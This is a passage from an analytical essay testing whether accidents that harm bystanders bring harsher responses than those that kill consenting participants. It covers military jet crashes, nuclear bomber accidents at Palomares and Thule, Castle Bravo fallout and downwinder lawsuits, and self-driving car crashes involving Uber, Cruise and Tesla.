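| Remscheid, 1988 | 6 on the ground, 1 pilot | Low flying stopped until the new year | No trial; about 13 million marks in damages | Higher minimum height from 1990 | Stayed in service |
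| Cavalese, 1998 | 20 in the cable car | Apology; joint inquiry | Acquittal over the deaths; about $1.9 million per victim | Closer Italian control from 1999 | Stayed in service |
| Ehime Maru, 2001 | 9 on the ship | Court of inquiry; visitors kept from the controls | Reprimand; about $28 million | Stricter rules for guests | Stayed in service |

### Less flying or more?

West Germany's responses fit the prediction that limits are harsher after bystander deaths. When many Starfighter pilots were dying in the 1960s, Draeger's report to parliament, *Bericht des Verteidigungsausschusses über die Beratungen zum Waffensystem „Starfighter“*, listed measures that included more staff, more flying hours and greater flight safety. After the Ramstein and Remscheid crashes, the government reduced flying.

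Officials who cared equally about pilots and residents might still have made both choices. Starfighter pilots died partly because they had too little practice, so more flying could protect them. To protect residents, an air force has to fly less, higher or elsewhere. The German armed forces have argued that limits on training leave crews with gaps in experience that extra practice in a crisis cannot fully close. If that is true, a higher minimum height makes residents safer but puts crews at somewhat greater risk.

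Bystander deaths made less difference for aerobatic displays. Crew deaths alone had led the West German air force to give up its own jet display teams in 1962. After Ramstein, the ban was mainly extended to visiting teams, such as the Italian one. The US Air Force kept its Thunderbirds team after four pilots died flying into the Nevada desert during practice in 1982. It replaced the team's aircraft with F-16s, and the team returned to shows the following year.

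The prediction fails for American submarines. Thresher's loss led to SUBSAFE, while the Ehime Maru's sinking led to stricter rules for visitors. But far more people died on Thresher, and its loss exposed faults that other submarines might share, whereas the Navy could attribute the Ehime Maru collision to one commander's mistakes.

In June 2017 the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a container ship off Japan, and seven of the destroyer's sailors died. Two months later another destroyer, USS John S. McCain, collided with a tanker, and ten of the destroyer's sailors died. The Navy ordered a worldwide pause in operations, dismissed the admiral commanding its Seventh Fleet and charged both destroyers' captains with negligent homicide, although it later dropped those charges. Waddle, whose submarine had killed nine outsiders, never faced a court-martial. The comparison is imperfect, because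 the accidents were 16 years apart and the Navy was responding to two collisions in one summer, but it suggests that the Navy can respond more harshly when the dead are its own sailors.

The prediction may hold better on land because people there remain in danger. After the Remscheid crash, residents had reason to expect more jets overhead the following week, whereas few people spend much time on the stretch of ocean where Greeneville surfaced. Continuing exposure therefore explains the contrast between low-level flying and submarines at least as well as consent does. Italy's height limit also fits this explanation, because Italy imposed it before anyone died at Cavalese.

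### Farnborough

In five of these accidents, the armed forces kept the aircraft or submarine, and any restrictions applied to where or how crews used it. After the accident at Farnborough in September 1952, the aircraft itself had to be modified. A prototype jet fighter, the de Havilland DH.110, broke up during a display, killing the pilot, John Derry, and his observer, Anthony Richards. Debris fell into the crowd and killed 29 spectators. The show continued, and another test pilot, Neville Duke, flew his display soon afterwards.

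The authorities grounded the remaining DH.110 until de Havilland had corrected a weakness in the wing. The Royal Navy later adopted the design as the Sea Vixen, and the manufacturer built about 150 of them. The Farnborough air show continued under stricter rules to keep displays away from the crowd, and it was still running in July 2026.

This is a counterexample to the idea that only the place or practice changes, but the cause of the accident explains most of the difference. Engineers can repair a weak wing. At Ramstein, Cavalese and off Hawaii, the machines had worked as their crews directed, so there was little to gain from grounding them. Mechanical failure does not always have the same effect, since the F-100 kept flying after one of them destroyed part of a school at Miyamori.

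The victims' consent also cannot explain why Britain and West Germany responded differently to the accidents at Farnborough and Ramstein. The victims at Farnborough, like most of those at Ramstein, had come to watch an air show, but Britain resumed the flying almost at once, while West Germany banned aerobatics. More people died at Ramstein, and many West Germans already objected to military flying. The Farnborough show was also a sales event for an industry that Britain considered vital.

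A British accident in 2015 fits the consent explanation better. During a display at Shoreham, a vintage Hawker Hunter crashed onto a main road beside the airport and killed 11 people. The organizers never held the show again. It killed far fewer people than the Farnborough accident, but the victims were on a public road outside the airfield. However, Shoreham was a charity event whose organizers had much less reason to continue than the aircraft industry did, and attitudes to risk had changed in the 63 years between the two accidents.

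### Foreign victims and their governments

Most of the people killed at Ramstein, Remscheid and Cavalese were not citizens of the country whose aircraft killed them. They and their families could not vote there, which should have made their deaths easier to ignore. But they died in allied countries where the United States wanted to keep its bases, so the host governments could ask for things the families could not.

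In May 1999 the US Congress rejected a $40 million fund for the Cavalese victims, or $2 million for each of the 20 dead. In December the Italian parliament approved about $1.9 million each, so the families received nearly as much as the fund would have given them. NATO's treaties obliged the United States to pay 75% of the compensation, about $28.5 million (0.75 × 20 × $1.9 million).

Only three of the 20 victims were Italian, while seven were German and five Belgian. But the accident happened in an Italian valley, and Italy also hosted the base and had a treaty claim to part of the money. This suggests the location of an accident can matter more than the victims' nationality. Host governments would have had similar leverage over the nuclear bombers that crashed at Palomares in Spain and Thule in Greenland.

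Okinawans in 1959 had no such government to act for them. They could not vote in American elections, and Japan did not govern the island. In 2001 Japan was a sovereign ally of the United States. After the Ehime Maru sank, President Bush apologized, and the Navy lifted the wreck from about 600 meters of water and recovered eight of the nine bodies. The operation cost about $60 million, more than twice the compensation. The 42 years between the accidents may also help explain the different responses, but the Okinawans' lack of political power probably mattered.

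When armed forces accidentally killed bystanders in their own country, the accidents did not lead to much stricter limits. In December 1990, an Italian air force pilot ejected from a burning MB-326 jet, which then hit a school at Casalecchio di Reno, near Bologna, and killed twelve students. A court convicted the pilot and two senior officers of involuntary manslaughter, but they won on appeal. In San Diego in 2008, a Marine Corps F/A-18 fell on a house and killed four members of one family. The Marines relieved four officers of duty, and a federal judge awarded the relatives about $17.8 million, but the jets kept flying from the same base.

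## What changed when nuclear bombers and bomb tests exposed the public to contamination?

At Ramstein and Cavalese, the harm to bystanders was obvious on the day of each accident. A crashed nuclear bomber can harm bystanders without killing them, by scattering plutonium where they live. From 1958 to 1968, the United States kept some B-52s on airborne nuclear alert so that a surprise Soviet attack could not destroy the whole bomber force on the ground. The main phase, code-named Chrome Dome, began in 1961. At times 12 armed bombers were in the air at once, each on a 24-hour flight.

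Five of these bombers crashed in seven years. The aircraft and mission were much the same each time, but some crashes harmed only airmen while others contaminated foreign territory. Airborne alert is therefore one of the closest comparisons available within a single program.

### Five crashes

A hydrogen bomb contains conventional explosives that start the nuclear reaction by squeezing a core of plutonium or uranium. If a crash sets them off unevenly, there should be no nuclear explosion, but the blast can scatter the core as dust. Early bombers carried the core in a separate capsule. In the late 1950s the military introduced sealed-pit bombs, which had the core built in and were ready for immediate use. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), a collection of declassified documents, includes a warning from Lewis Strauss, chairman of the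 Atomic Energy Commission, that a crash could now spread plutonium and might force an evacuation.

| Crash | Airmen killed | What happened to the bombs | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldsboro, North Carolina, January 1961 | 3 | One landed by parachute; the other shattered, leaving uranium in a field | Stronger B-52s; flights continued |
| Yuba City, California, March 1961 | 0 | Both broke loose; no contamination | Flights continued |
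| Savage Mountain, Maryland, January 1964 | 3 | Both stayed in the wreckage, nearly intact | Flights continued |
| Palomares, Spain, January 1966 | 7 | Plutonium on farmland; one bomb lost at sea for 80 days | No more nuclear flights over Spain |
| Thule, Greenland, January 1968 | 1 | All four broke up; plutonium on the sea ice | Nuclear weapons off the alert flights the next day |

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome* (2011) describes how each crash happened. At Goldsboro, a wing failed. At Yuba City, a loss of cabin pressure forced the bomber to fly low, and it burned too much fuel to reach its tanker. At Savage Mountain, a blizzard tore the tail off a bomber flying home, and two of the three dead survived bailing out but died in the snow. The Palomares bomber collided with the tanker refueling it. The crew at Thule had stowed seat cushions too close to a heat source,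 and the cabin caught fire.

The number of airmen killed does little to explain the government's response. Armed flights continued on other routes after seven airmen died at Palomares, but stopped after one died at Thule. None of the five crashes killed a bystander on impact. The obvious reading is that the government tolerated the deaths of volunteers but gave up the flights once they had contaminated other people's land. That would support the consent explanation, and would also mean that the response can be harsher even when no bystander dies.

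### Contamination or diplomacy?

The two crashes that scattered plutonium were also the only two that happened abroad, so the comparison cannot show whether the United States was responding to the contamination or to the objections of foreign governments.

The Goldsboro accident came closest to a catastrophe for the public but changed the flights least. When the bomber broke up, the forces on its bombs began the sequence that prepares them to explode. Engineers at Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, found that one switch, still in its safe position, had prevented a nuclear explosion in the bomb that landed by parachute. In the other bomb, the impact turned the same kind of switch to "armed" but also broke its contacts. Robert McNamara, who had become defense secretary days before the crash, later said that the country had escaped a nuclear explosion "by the slightest margin of chance".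 The Air Force strengthened the B-52 and, after weeks of digging for the missing uranium, paid for an easement so that nobody else could excavate there. It could limit its response to these steps partly because people in North Carolina did not know how close the bomb had come to exploding.

At Palomares, the Air Force could not keep the accident quiet. More than 1,600 of its personnel helped clean up the site and haul away tons of soil, while the Navy used more than 30 ships to search the seabed for the missing bomb. Eight days after the crash, the United States announced that it would stop flying nuclear weapons over Spain, and Spain soon formally banned such flights. Although Francisco Franco's dictatorship did not have to answer to voters, it controlled bases that the Americans needed.

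Denmark had more reason to object to the crash at Thule, because its policy since 1957 had barred nuclear weapons from its soil in peacetime. The crash also came less than 48 hours before a Danish election. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, part of the State Department's published record, describes what followed. On 22 January, Ambassador Katherine White warned Washington that the repercussions could be severe. Within hours, Denmark's foreign minister and prime minister both said publicly that their nuclear policy covered Greenland's airspace. American officials had understood the policy differently, and reaching a new agreement took four months of talks.

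The embassy also wanted Washington to stress that the bomber had diverted to Thule in an emergency and had not been on a routine flight there. This was false, as Kristensen (2004) explains in *The Airborne Alert Program Over Greenland*. An armed B-52 circled above Thule continuously to monitor a radar station that would warn of a Soviet missile attack. If the station stopped communicating, the crew could tell whether an attack or a technical fault was the cause.

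Danish leaders were more complicit than their statements implied. In 1957 Prime Minister H. C. Hansen had tacitly let the United States keep nuclear weapons in Greenland, and some stayed there until 1965. In 1968 the Danish public found out. Four intact bombs on the ice would have embarrassed the government almost as much as four broken ones, so publicity may have done more than contamination to end the armed flights.

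The Americans wanted to leave the B-52's wreckage where it was, according to *How a B-52 Crash in Greenland Became One of the Cold War's Worst Nuclear Accidents* (2026), but Danish scientists insisted on its removal. One Danish official, quoted in the National Security Archive's *The United States and Greenland* (2025), told the Americans not to "dump your garbage in someone else's doorway". About 700 people worked through the Arctic winter and the following summer, and shipped some 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated snow, ice and water to the United States.

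However, the National Security Archive (2025) describes a secret understanding with the Danes that reaffirmed that Greenland would be free of nuclear weapons in peacetime but allowed them during a defense emergency.

### A program already in decline

Denmark could demand that the bombers stay away from Greenland, but it had no power over the rest of their routes. The Pentagon had little need left for the armed flights, which helps explain why they stopped everywhere.

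Missiles had taken over much of the bombers' work. Soviet planners could not easily destroy submarines at sea or missiles in underground silos, so the United States no longer relied on having a few bombers in the air. Radars such as the one at Thule also gave bombers on the ground more time to take off. Time reported plans to retire about 350 older B-52s, leaving 255, while the number of long-range missiles rose from 1,238 to 1,710. The *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* recommended keeping 1,000 Minuteman missiles and planning for 31 submarines armed with the new Poseidon missile.

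McNamara had proposed cutting the airborne alert, which would have saved about $123 million a year. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, objected, and the two sides settled on four bombers a day. It is unclear whether this happened before Palomares. If it happened afterward, the cut might have been partly a response to the accident. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the force was already down to four by then, but other accounts date McNamara's proposal to 1966, the year of the crash. The debate had at least begun before the crash, since papers listed under the National Security Archive's *Memorandum by the J-5 for the Joint Chiefs of Staff* (1965) include one that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs sent McNamara about the program in December 1965.

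Cost was therefore a reason to end the flights, but accidents accounted for little of that cost. The Thule cleanup cost about $9.4 million, less than a tenth of what McNamara hoped to save each year.

Most plausibly, missiles had made the armed flights dispensable, and the crash at Thule determined when they ended. Without the crash, the Joint Chiefs might have kept four bombers aloft for a few more years. If the same crash had happened in 1961, the United States would probably have rerouted the flights around Greenland, much as it kept them out of Spain in 1966. The crew's consent adds little to this explanation, because the government had been willing to give up most of the flights for reasons unrelated to accidents.

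Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, ordered the nuclear weapons off the airborne alert aircraft, but Kristensen shows that it kept flying missions without them, so "The flights ended the next day" is also an overstatement. By December 1969 the route for monitoring Thule avoided Greenland's airspace, even though the aircraft were unarmed. The order also did not bind later presidents. According to the political scientist Scott Sagan and the historian Jeremi Suri, Richard Nixon secretly sent nuclear-armed B-52s up again for a few days in October 1969 to pressure the Soviet Union. Other bombers stayed on ground alert until 1991.

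A 1959 Sandia study warned that an accidental nuclear explosion could bring public and diplomatic reactions "leading to disastrous curtailment of military readiness". The accidents at Palomares and Thule led to restrictions even though neither caused a nuclear explosion. Together they also prompted a safety review, which set a limit of one in a million on the yearly chance of an accidental nuclear explosion in an arsenal of 10,000 or more weapons. The crew deaths at Savage Mountain had not led to comparable changes.

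### Castle Bravo

Airborne alert kept nuclear weapons in reserve and spread contamination only by accident, whereas every nuclear test in the atmosphere spread it. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. It yielded 15 megatons, about two and a half times what its designers had expected, and the wind carried radioactive coral dust over inhabited islands to the east.

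On Rongelap, about 100 miles away, the dust fell like snow and children played in it. Many islanders developed burns and nausea and lost hair. The Americans evacuated Rongelap, and Utrik farther east, two to three days after the explosion.

The dust also fell on a Japanese tuna boat, the Lucky Dragon No. 5, whose 23 crewmen were fishing outside the danger zone the United States had announced. They had chosen a trade with dangers at sea but had not accepted the risks of a bomb test, so they were bystanders to it. All of them fell ill, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. American officials disputed that radiation had killed him, and Strauss told reporters that the boat must have been inside the zone. In January 1955 the United States paid Japan $2 million without admitting liability.

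Nine years after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, an American nuclear weapon had harmed Japanese people for a third time. People in Japan stopped buying tuna after inspectors found radioactive fish in the markets. A petition against hydrogen bombs, which women in a Tokyo suburb had helped to launch, had collected more than 30 million signatures by the summer of 1955, equal to roughly a third of the population. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing within five weeks of the explosion.

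The Marshallese also protested, with much less effect. The United States governed their islands on behalf of the United Nations, and the Marshallese petitioned the UN for an end to the tests. The UN's Trusteeship Council asked only for better precautions. American tests in the islands continued until 1958.

### The nine years before the test ban

The Lucky Dragon accident harmed bystanders but did not end atmospheric testing. The United States increased its testing from 6 tests in 1954 to 77 in 1958. That autumn the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began an informal moratorium while they negotiated, which lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. Two months later the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb ever tested, of about 50 megatons. The United States carried out 96 tests in 1962.

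The Partial Test Ban Treaty came in August 1963, nine years and five months after Bravo. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. France and China did not sign. France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974, and China until 1980.

Much of the delay arose because the two sides could not agree on how to detect cheating. Distant instruments can detect an explosion in the air, but in the early 1960s they could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but the Soviets accepted only a few visits. Leaving underground tests out of the treaty removed the problem. The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 had also made both governments more eager to reach an agreement.

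During those years the exposed public grew from a few islands and a boat to most of the Northern Hemisphere. Fallout contains strontium-90, which the body treats like calcium and stores in bones and teeth. Cows eat it with grass and children drink it in milk, so even parents who had never heard of Rongelap had reason to worry. In St. Louis, scientists and volunteers collected baby teeth, and by 1961 they had shown that strontium levels were rising.

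President Kennedy used this argument when he presented the treaty to Americans in July 1963. He conceded that the number of children who would fall ill might seem small, but said that this was "not a statistical issue". Fallout was one of four reasons he gave for the treaty, along with lower tension between the powers, fewer countries acquiring the bomb, and a slower arms race.

The treaty let the signatories keep most of what they wanted from testing. The United States had exploded its first fully contained underground bomb in 1957, so it could already test underground, and Kennedy won over doubtful senators and generals partly by promising a vigorous underground program. About 700 of the country's more than 1,000 tests came after the treaty. The American stockpile grew from about 1,700 warheads in 1954 to 31,000 in 1967.

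American and Soviet atmospheric testing ended while the weapons programs grew, much as the hypothetical air force moves its low flying to an uninhabited moor. Once the fallout from these tests stopped, public protest against testing largely subsided, although the weapons could now kill far more people than before and nobody had consented to that danger either. If people had mainly objected to a risk they had never agreed to, moving the tests underground should have satisfied them less than it did. The end of their continuing exposure to fallout explains the change better, though the treaty also made the Cold War seem less dangerous, which may have quieted the protests by itself.

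### Why exposed civilians lost in court

One rival explanation is that governments might respond more harshly to the deaths of bystanders because bystanders can sue. This does not explain the response to nuclear tests, because the people exposed mostly lost their lawsuits.

The United States conducted about 100 of its nuclear tests in the atmosphere over Nevada. The Atomic Energy Commission preferred to test when the wind blew away from Las Vegas and Los Angeles, toward the small towns of Utah and northern Arizona. The people who lived there call themselves downwinders. In 1979 they filed a lawsuit, *Allen v. United States*, which grew to include nearly 1,200 people who blamed fallout for cancers and deaths.

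They sued under the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which lets people claim damages when government employees are negligent. The law excludes claims over a "discretionary function", meaning a decision that officials were free to make on policy grounds, even if they abused that freedom. As the Supreme Court later set out the test, a court asks two questions:

1. Did a law or rule tell the official exactly what to do? If so, the official had no discretion, and the victim can sue over a failure to obey it.
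2. If the official had a choice, was it the kind of choice that involves weighing social, economic or political policy? If so, the government is immune.

Both sides accepted that the decision to test bombs was a matter of policy. The downwinders argued that the government had run the tests carelessly, by failing to measure the fallout properly or to tell people how to protect themselves. Staying indoors and washing food would have taken little effort. In 1984 Bruce Jenkins, a federal judge in Utah, agreed that the government had been negligent and awarded damages in ten of 24 sample claims.

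In 1987 an appeals court overturned the decision. It held that choosing how much to monitor and what to tell the public was part of the same policy as the testing, since officials had weighed safety against secrecy, cost and public alarm. The downwinders could not identify a specific rule that anyone had broken. One judge wrote that the outcome was unfair but that only Congress could remedy it. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

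Relatives of the family killed by a Marine Corps jet in San Diego fared better because maintaining and flying an aircraft badly is an ordinary mistake, not a policy decision. The exception for policy decisions therefore protects the government most when it exposes the public deliberately. The Feres doctrine also barred suits by soldiers whom the Army had marched toward the explosions. The soldiers' families and the downwinders had no remedy either, even though some of the soldiers had volunteered and the downwinders had not.

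People outside the United States also struggled to recover damages. Almost 200 Danes who had worked on the Thule cleanup took legal action against the United States in 1987 and lost. A study had found more cancer among the workers than in the general population but could not show that radiation was the cause. In 1995 the Danish government paid about 1,700 workers 50,000 kroner each. The Marshall Islands accepted a $150 million settlement in 1986 that barred the islanders from suing in American courts. A tribunal set up under the settlement later awarded more than $2 billion, most of which remains unpaid.

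### Payment by statute

In 1990 Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act, apologizing to those affected and offering them fixed payments. The appeals court had said that only Congress could provide such relief. A downwinder had to show only that they had lived in a listed county for long enough during the tests and later developed one of the listed diseases. Claimants did not have to prove that fallout caused their illness, which is almost impossible for a single case of cancer.

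The original payments are hard to reconcile with the idea that governments owe more to people who never accepted a risk. Downwinders, who were bystanders, received $50,000, people who had taken part in the tests $75,000, and uranium miners, who had chosen their work, $100,000. Congress had other reasons for paying the miners the most. The evidence linking radon in the mines to lung cancer was strong, and the government had known of the danger and not warned them, so their choice was poorly informed.

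By the time the law expired in June 2024, the government had approved more than 40,000 claims, worth over $2.6 billion. Congress revived and expanded it in July 2025. Downwinders, test participants and uranium workers can now each receive $100,000. The law covers people in more of the West, including those in New Mexico exposed by the first nuclear test in 1945, whom Congress had left out for 35 years. It also covers residents of parts of Missouri, Tennessee, Kentucky and Alaska affected by nuclear waste or tests. Claimants have until 31 December 2027 to file.

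The airmen who cleaned up Palomares and Thule waited even longer than the original downwinders for help from Congress. In 2022, 56 years after Palomares, Congress made it easier for them to claim veterans' benefits by presuming that certain cancers resulted from the cleanup.

The payments cannot explain why atmospheric testing and airborne alert ended, because they came decades afterward. When the governments signed the treaty in 1963, nobody had won significant damages over fallout in an American court. Utah sheep ranchers had sued in the 1950s and lost. American officials therefore had little reason to fear lawsuits.

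### Counting the dead and the exposed

The contamination at Palomares and Thule led to restrictions although no bystander was known to have died from it, so harm to the public does not have to be lethal to matter. In both cases, an allied government objected to danger on its own territory, and its grounds would have been much the same whether the crash killed nobody or ten people. The longer-term health effects are less certain. Some plutonium is still in the ground at Palomares, and in 2015 the United States and Spain signed a statement of intent to remove more of it.

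Fallout from the tests is different because it probably killed many people. Two American health agencies later estimated about 11,000 additional cancer deaths in the United States alone. But these deaths could not be traced to an identifiable accident, and most of the victims had no way of knowing that fallout had harmed them. The Lucky Dragon's radio operator was the only victim the public could name, and testing continued for years after he died. Politicians in 1963 could use the fear that contaminated milk might harm children more easily than they could use his death. Radiation also arouses dread, so people may have reacted more strongly to this exposure than to an equally deadly one from car exhaust, for example.

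Continuing exposure therefore seems to have mattered more than the number already dead, but only when the exposed people knew about it and had some political power. The people of Rongelap were among the most heavily exposed and had the least power. In 1957 the United States told them their atoll was safe and took them home. Many later developed thyroid tumors, and a young man who had been a baby at the time of the test died of leukemia in 1972. In 1985 the islanders left again, on a Greenpeace ship, because they no longer believed the American assurances.

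## Do self-driving cars fare worse after killing a pedestrian than after killing their own driver?

People exposed to fallout could rarely get compensation from a government because of its legal immunity. Carmakers don't have that immunity, so users and bystanders harmed by their cars can both sue. The best-known self-driving car accidents each killed or injured only a few people, so the number of deaths explains little of the difference in response.

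The drivers who died were mostly using driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes while a human watches the road and remains responsible. The two projects that stopped after accidents, Uber's and Cruise's, were developing fully automated cars, and Cruise ran robotaxis that carried passengers with nobody at the wheel. This weakens the comparison between Tesla and these companies, because the technologies differ as well as the victims.

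| Accident | Who was harmed | Stop | What became of the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, Florida, 2016 | Tesla driver, killed | None | Tesla kept selling driver assistance |
| Tempe, Arizona, 2018 | Pedestrian, killed by an Uber test car | About nine months | Uber sold it in December 2020 |
| Key Largo, Florida, 2019 | Two people beside a parked car, one killed and one injured by a Tesla | None | Tesla kept selling driver assistance |
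| San Francisco, 2023 | Pedestrian, badly injured by a Cruise robotaxi | Driverless service never resumed | General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024 |

### When the driver died

In May 2016 Joshua Brown was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Florida when a truck turned across the highway. Neither he nor the car braked, and he died in the crash. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, investigated until January 2017 and found no defect. Tesla never switched Autopilot off. In September 2016 it released an update that relied more on radar and locked drivers out of Autopilot if they kept ignoring warnings.

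The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, was more critical. It concluded that Brown had relied too heavily on Autopilot and that Tesla had let him use it on a kind of road it was not designed for.

The consent explanation predicts a mild response like this one. Tesla tells drivers to stay alert when they use Autopilot, although accepting that instruction is much vaguer consent than signing a waiver, as Titan's passengers did. But Tesla and the regulators could also blame Brown's inattention, which would explain the mild response even if consent didn't matter.

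Tesla also won the first trials over people hurt inside its cars. In April 2023 a Los Angeles jury rejected a claim by Justine Hsu, whose Model S had swerved into a median while on Autopilot. That October a jury in Riverside County, California, found no manufacturing defect in the Model 3 in which Micah Lee died in 2019. Fortune (2025) reported that many similar cases never reached a jury because courts dismissed them or Tesla settled.

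Two of the claimants in the Riverside case were Lee's passengers. They lost too, although one was an eight-year-old boy who can hardly have chosen to rely on Autopilot. Whether they had consented seems to have mattered less than whether the jury thought the car was defective.

### Uber in Tempe

Elaine Herzberg had no connection with the car that killed her. On the night of 18 March 2018 she was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when an Uber test car hit her at 39 miles an hour. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), several safeguards failed in turn:

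1. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.
2. By the time the software determined that a collision was imminent, it could no longer avoid one within its braking limits. Uber had designed the system to leave emergency braking to the human operator.
3. Uber had also deactivated the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.
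4. The operator was looking at her phone. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

The software changed its classification of Herzberg several times. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk (Fortune, 2019). Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

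The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. It also blamed Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs. A bystander can therefore be partly at fault without having agreed to any risk from automated cars.

Uber stopped its road tests everywhere after the crash. Eight days later, Arizona's governor suspended Uber's permission to test in the state but let its competitors continue. Uber closed its Arizona operation that May and returned to public roads in Pittsburgh in December, with two employees in each car. The stop lasted about nine months, compared with 41 months for Virgin Galactic after its copilot's death.

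Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The NTSB recommended stricter federal rules for companies testing on public roads, including compulsory safety self-assessments, which NHTSA had left voluntary. NHTSA (2020) acknowledged the recommendations in a letter. The agency did not halt testing nationally.

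In December 2020 Uber handed its self-driving unit to a competitor, Aurora, and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. The tests had resumed almost two years earlier, and Uber was now trying to cut its losses during the pandemic. Herzberg's death damaged the project, but it would be an exaggeration to say that her death ended it.

### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

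Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to carry the public and to test without a driver. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date. CBS News reported that Cruise could still test with a safety driver in the car. Within days, however, the company halted its driverless cars nationwide. Its chief executive resigned in November, and it dismissed about a quarter of its staff in December.

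Cruise began driving again in Phoenix in the spring of 2024 with people at the wheel, but it never resumed driverless service. In December 2024 its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion, and moved the engineers to driver assistance for private cars.

An earlier accident allows a rough comparison within the same program. In August 2023 a Cruise robotaxi collided with a fire engine in San Francisco, and the robotaxi's passenger went to the hospital. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet in the city during the agency's investigation. This restriction after a passenger's injury was milder than the suspension after a bystander's injury, as the consent explanation predicts.

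But the two accidents differed in other ways. The passenger's injuries were minor, while the pedestrian's were severe. Cruise already had a bad record by October, and the August accident had alarmed the authorities partly because it involved a fire engine on its way to an emergency.

### The Benavides verdict

Tesla's case is a better comparison of users and bystanders, because the company and much of the technology stayed the same. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. Naibel Benavides, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Chevrolet. She died, and he was severely injured.

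No regulator took Autopilot off the road, and Tesla continued to sell it. So far, a bystander's death had changed no more than Brown's.

In the lawsuit, by contrast, a federal jury in Miami in August 2025 assigned 67% of the fault to McGee, who had already settled with the victims, and 33% to Tesla. The jury valued the victims' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. It added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

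Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that the victims were unusual because most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. The victims' lawyers criticized the name "Autopilot", Tesla's decision to let people use the system on roads it was not designed for, and its weak checks on driver attention. They also suggested that Tesla had deleted data from the crash, which may have made the jury more willing to punish the company. Punitive damages made up more than four fifths of the award.

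The verdict may still be overturned on appeal. Judge Beth Bloom upheld it in February 2026, holding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the federal court of appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 the company was still asking the court to overturn the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness, not any defect, caused the crash. The victims' side replies that Tesla misled McGee about how safe Autopilot was.

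The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court in July either to reverse the verdict against Tesla or to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技 (*Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡*, 2026). The limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million if it applied to Tesla's $42.6 million share of the compensation, but would change nothing if it applied to the full $129 million. Business groups say the verdict could stifle innovation. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies in Curley's *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (2026) that such awards encourage companies to make safer products.

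### Would the driver have collected anything?

If McGee had been the one injured, with losses of $129 million, and a jury had divided the fault the same way, the amount he could have recovered from Tesla would depend on the state. The table applies to states where a company pays only its own share of the damages, as in Florida.

| Rule | Driver 67% at fault | Bystander with no fault |
|---|---|---|
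| Pure comparative fault: the court subtracts the claimant's own share | $42.6 million | $42.6 million |
| Modified comparative fault, in most states: a claimant with more than half the fault gets nothing | Nothing | $42.6 million |
| Contributory negligence, in a few states: a claimant with any fault gets nothing | Nothing | $42.6 million |

In most states, then, Tesla would have owed nothing to a driver with equally severe injuries. Some states also let a blameless victim collect the full damages from any defendant who is partly responsible, so a bystander in one of those states might have recovered all $129 million from Tesla.

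This gives companies a financial reason to fear harming bystanders more than harming their own customers. But comparative fault reduces an award because the victim was careless, not because the victim consented to the risk. An attentive driver whose car swerved into a wall could bear no fault, even though he had chosen to use the system. Herzberg might have lost part of any award because she crossed outside a crosswalk, although she had never agreed to share the road with an experimental car. Uber settled with her family within two weeks, so no court had to decide whether she was partly at fault.

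The rules also don't explain why Tesla won the two trials in 2023. California uses pure comparative fault, so a driver who was 67% responsible could still have collected a third of the damages. The juries sided with Tesla without reaching that calculation. Florida had the same rule at the time of the Key Largo crash and didn't adopt the stricter one until 2023.

Tesla lost one bystander case and won two occupant cases. That is a small sample, and the evidence differed between the trials. In the Riverside case, for example, the jury heard that Lee had been drinking. Juries may be harder on a company that has harmed an outsider, but the verdicts could also reflect growing distrust of Tesla between 2023 and 2025.

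### What people thought after Herzberg's death

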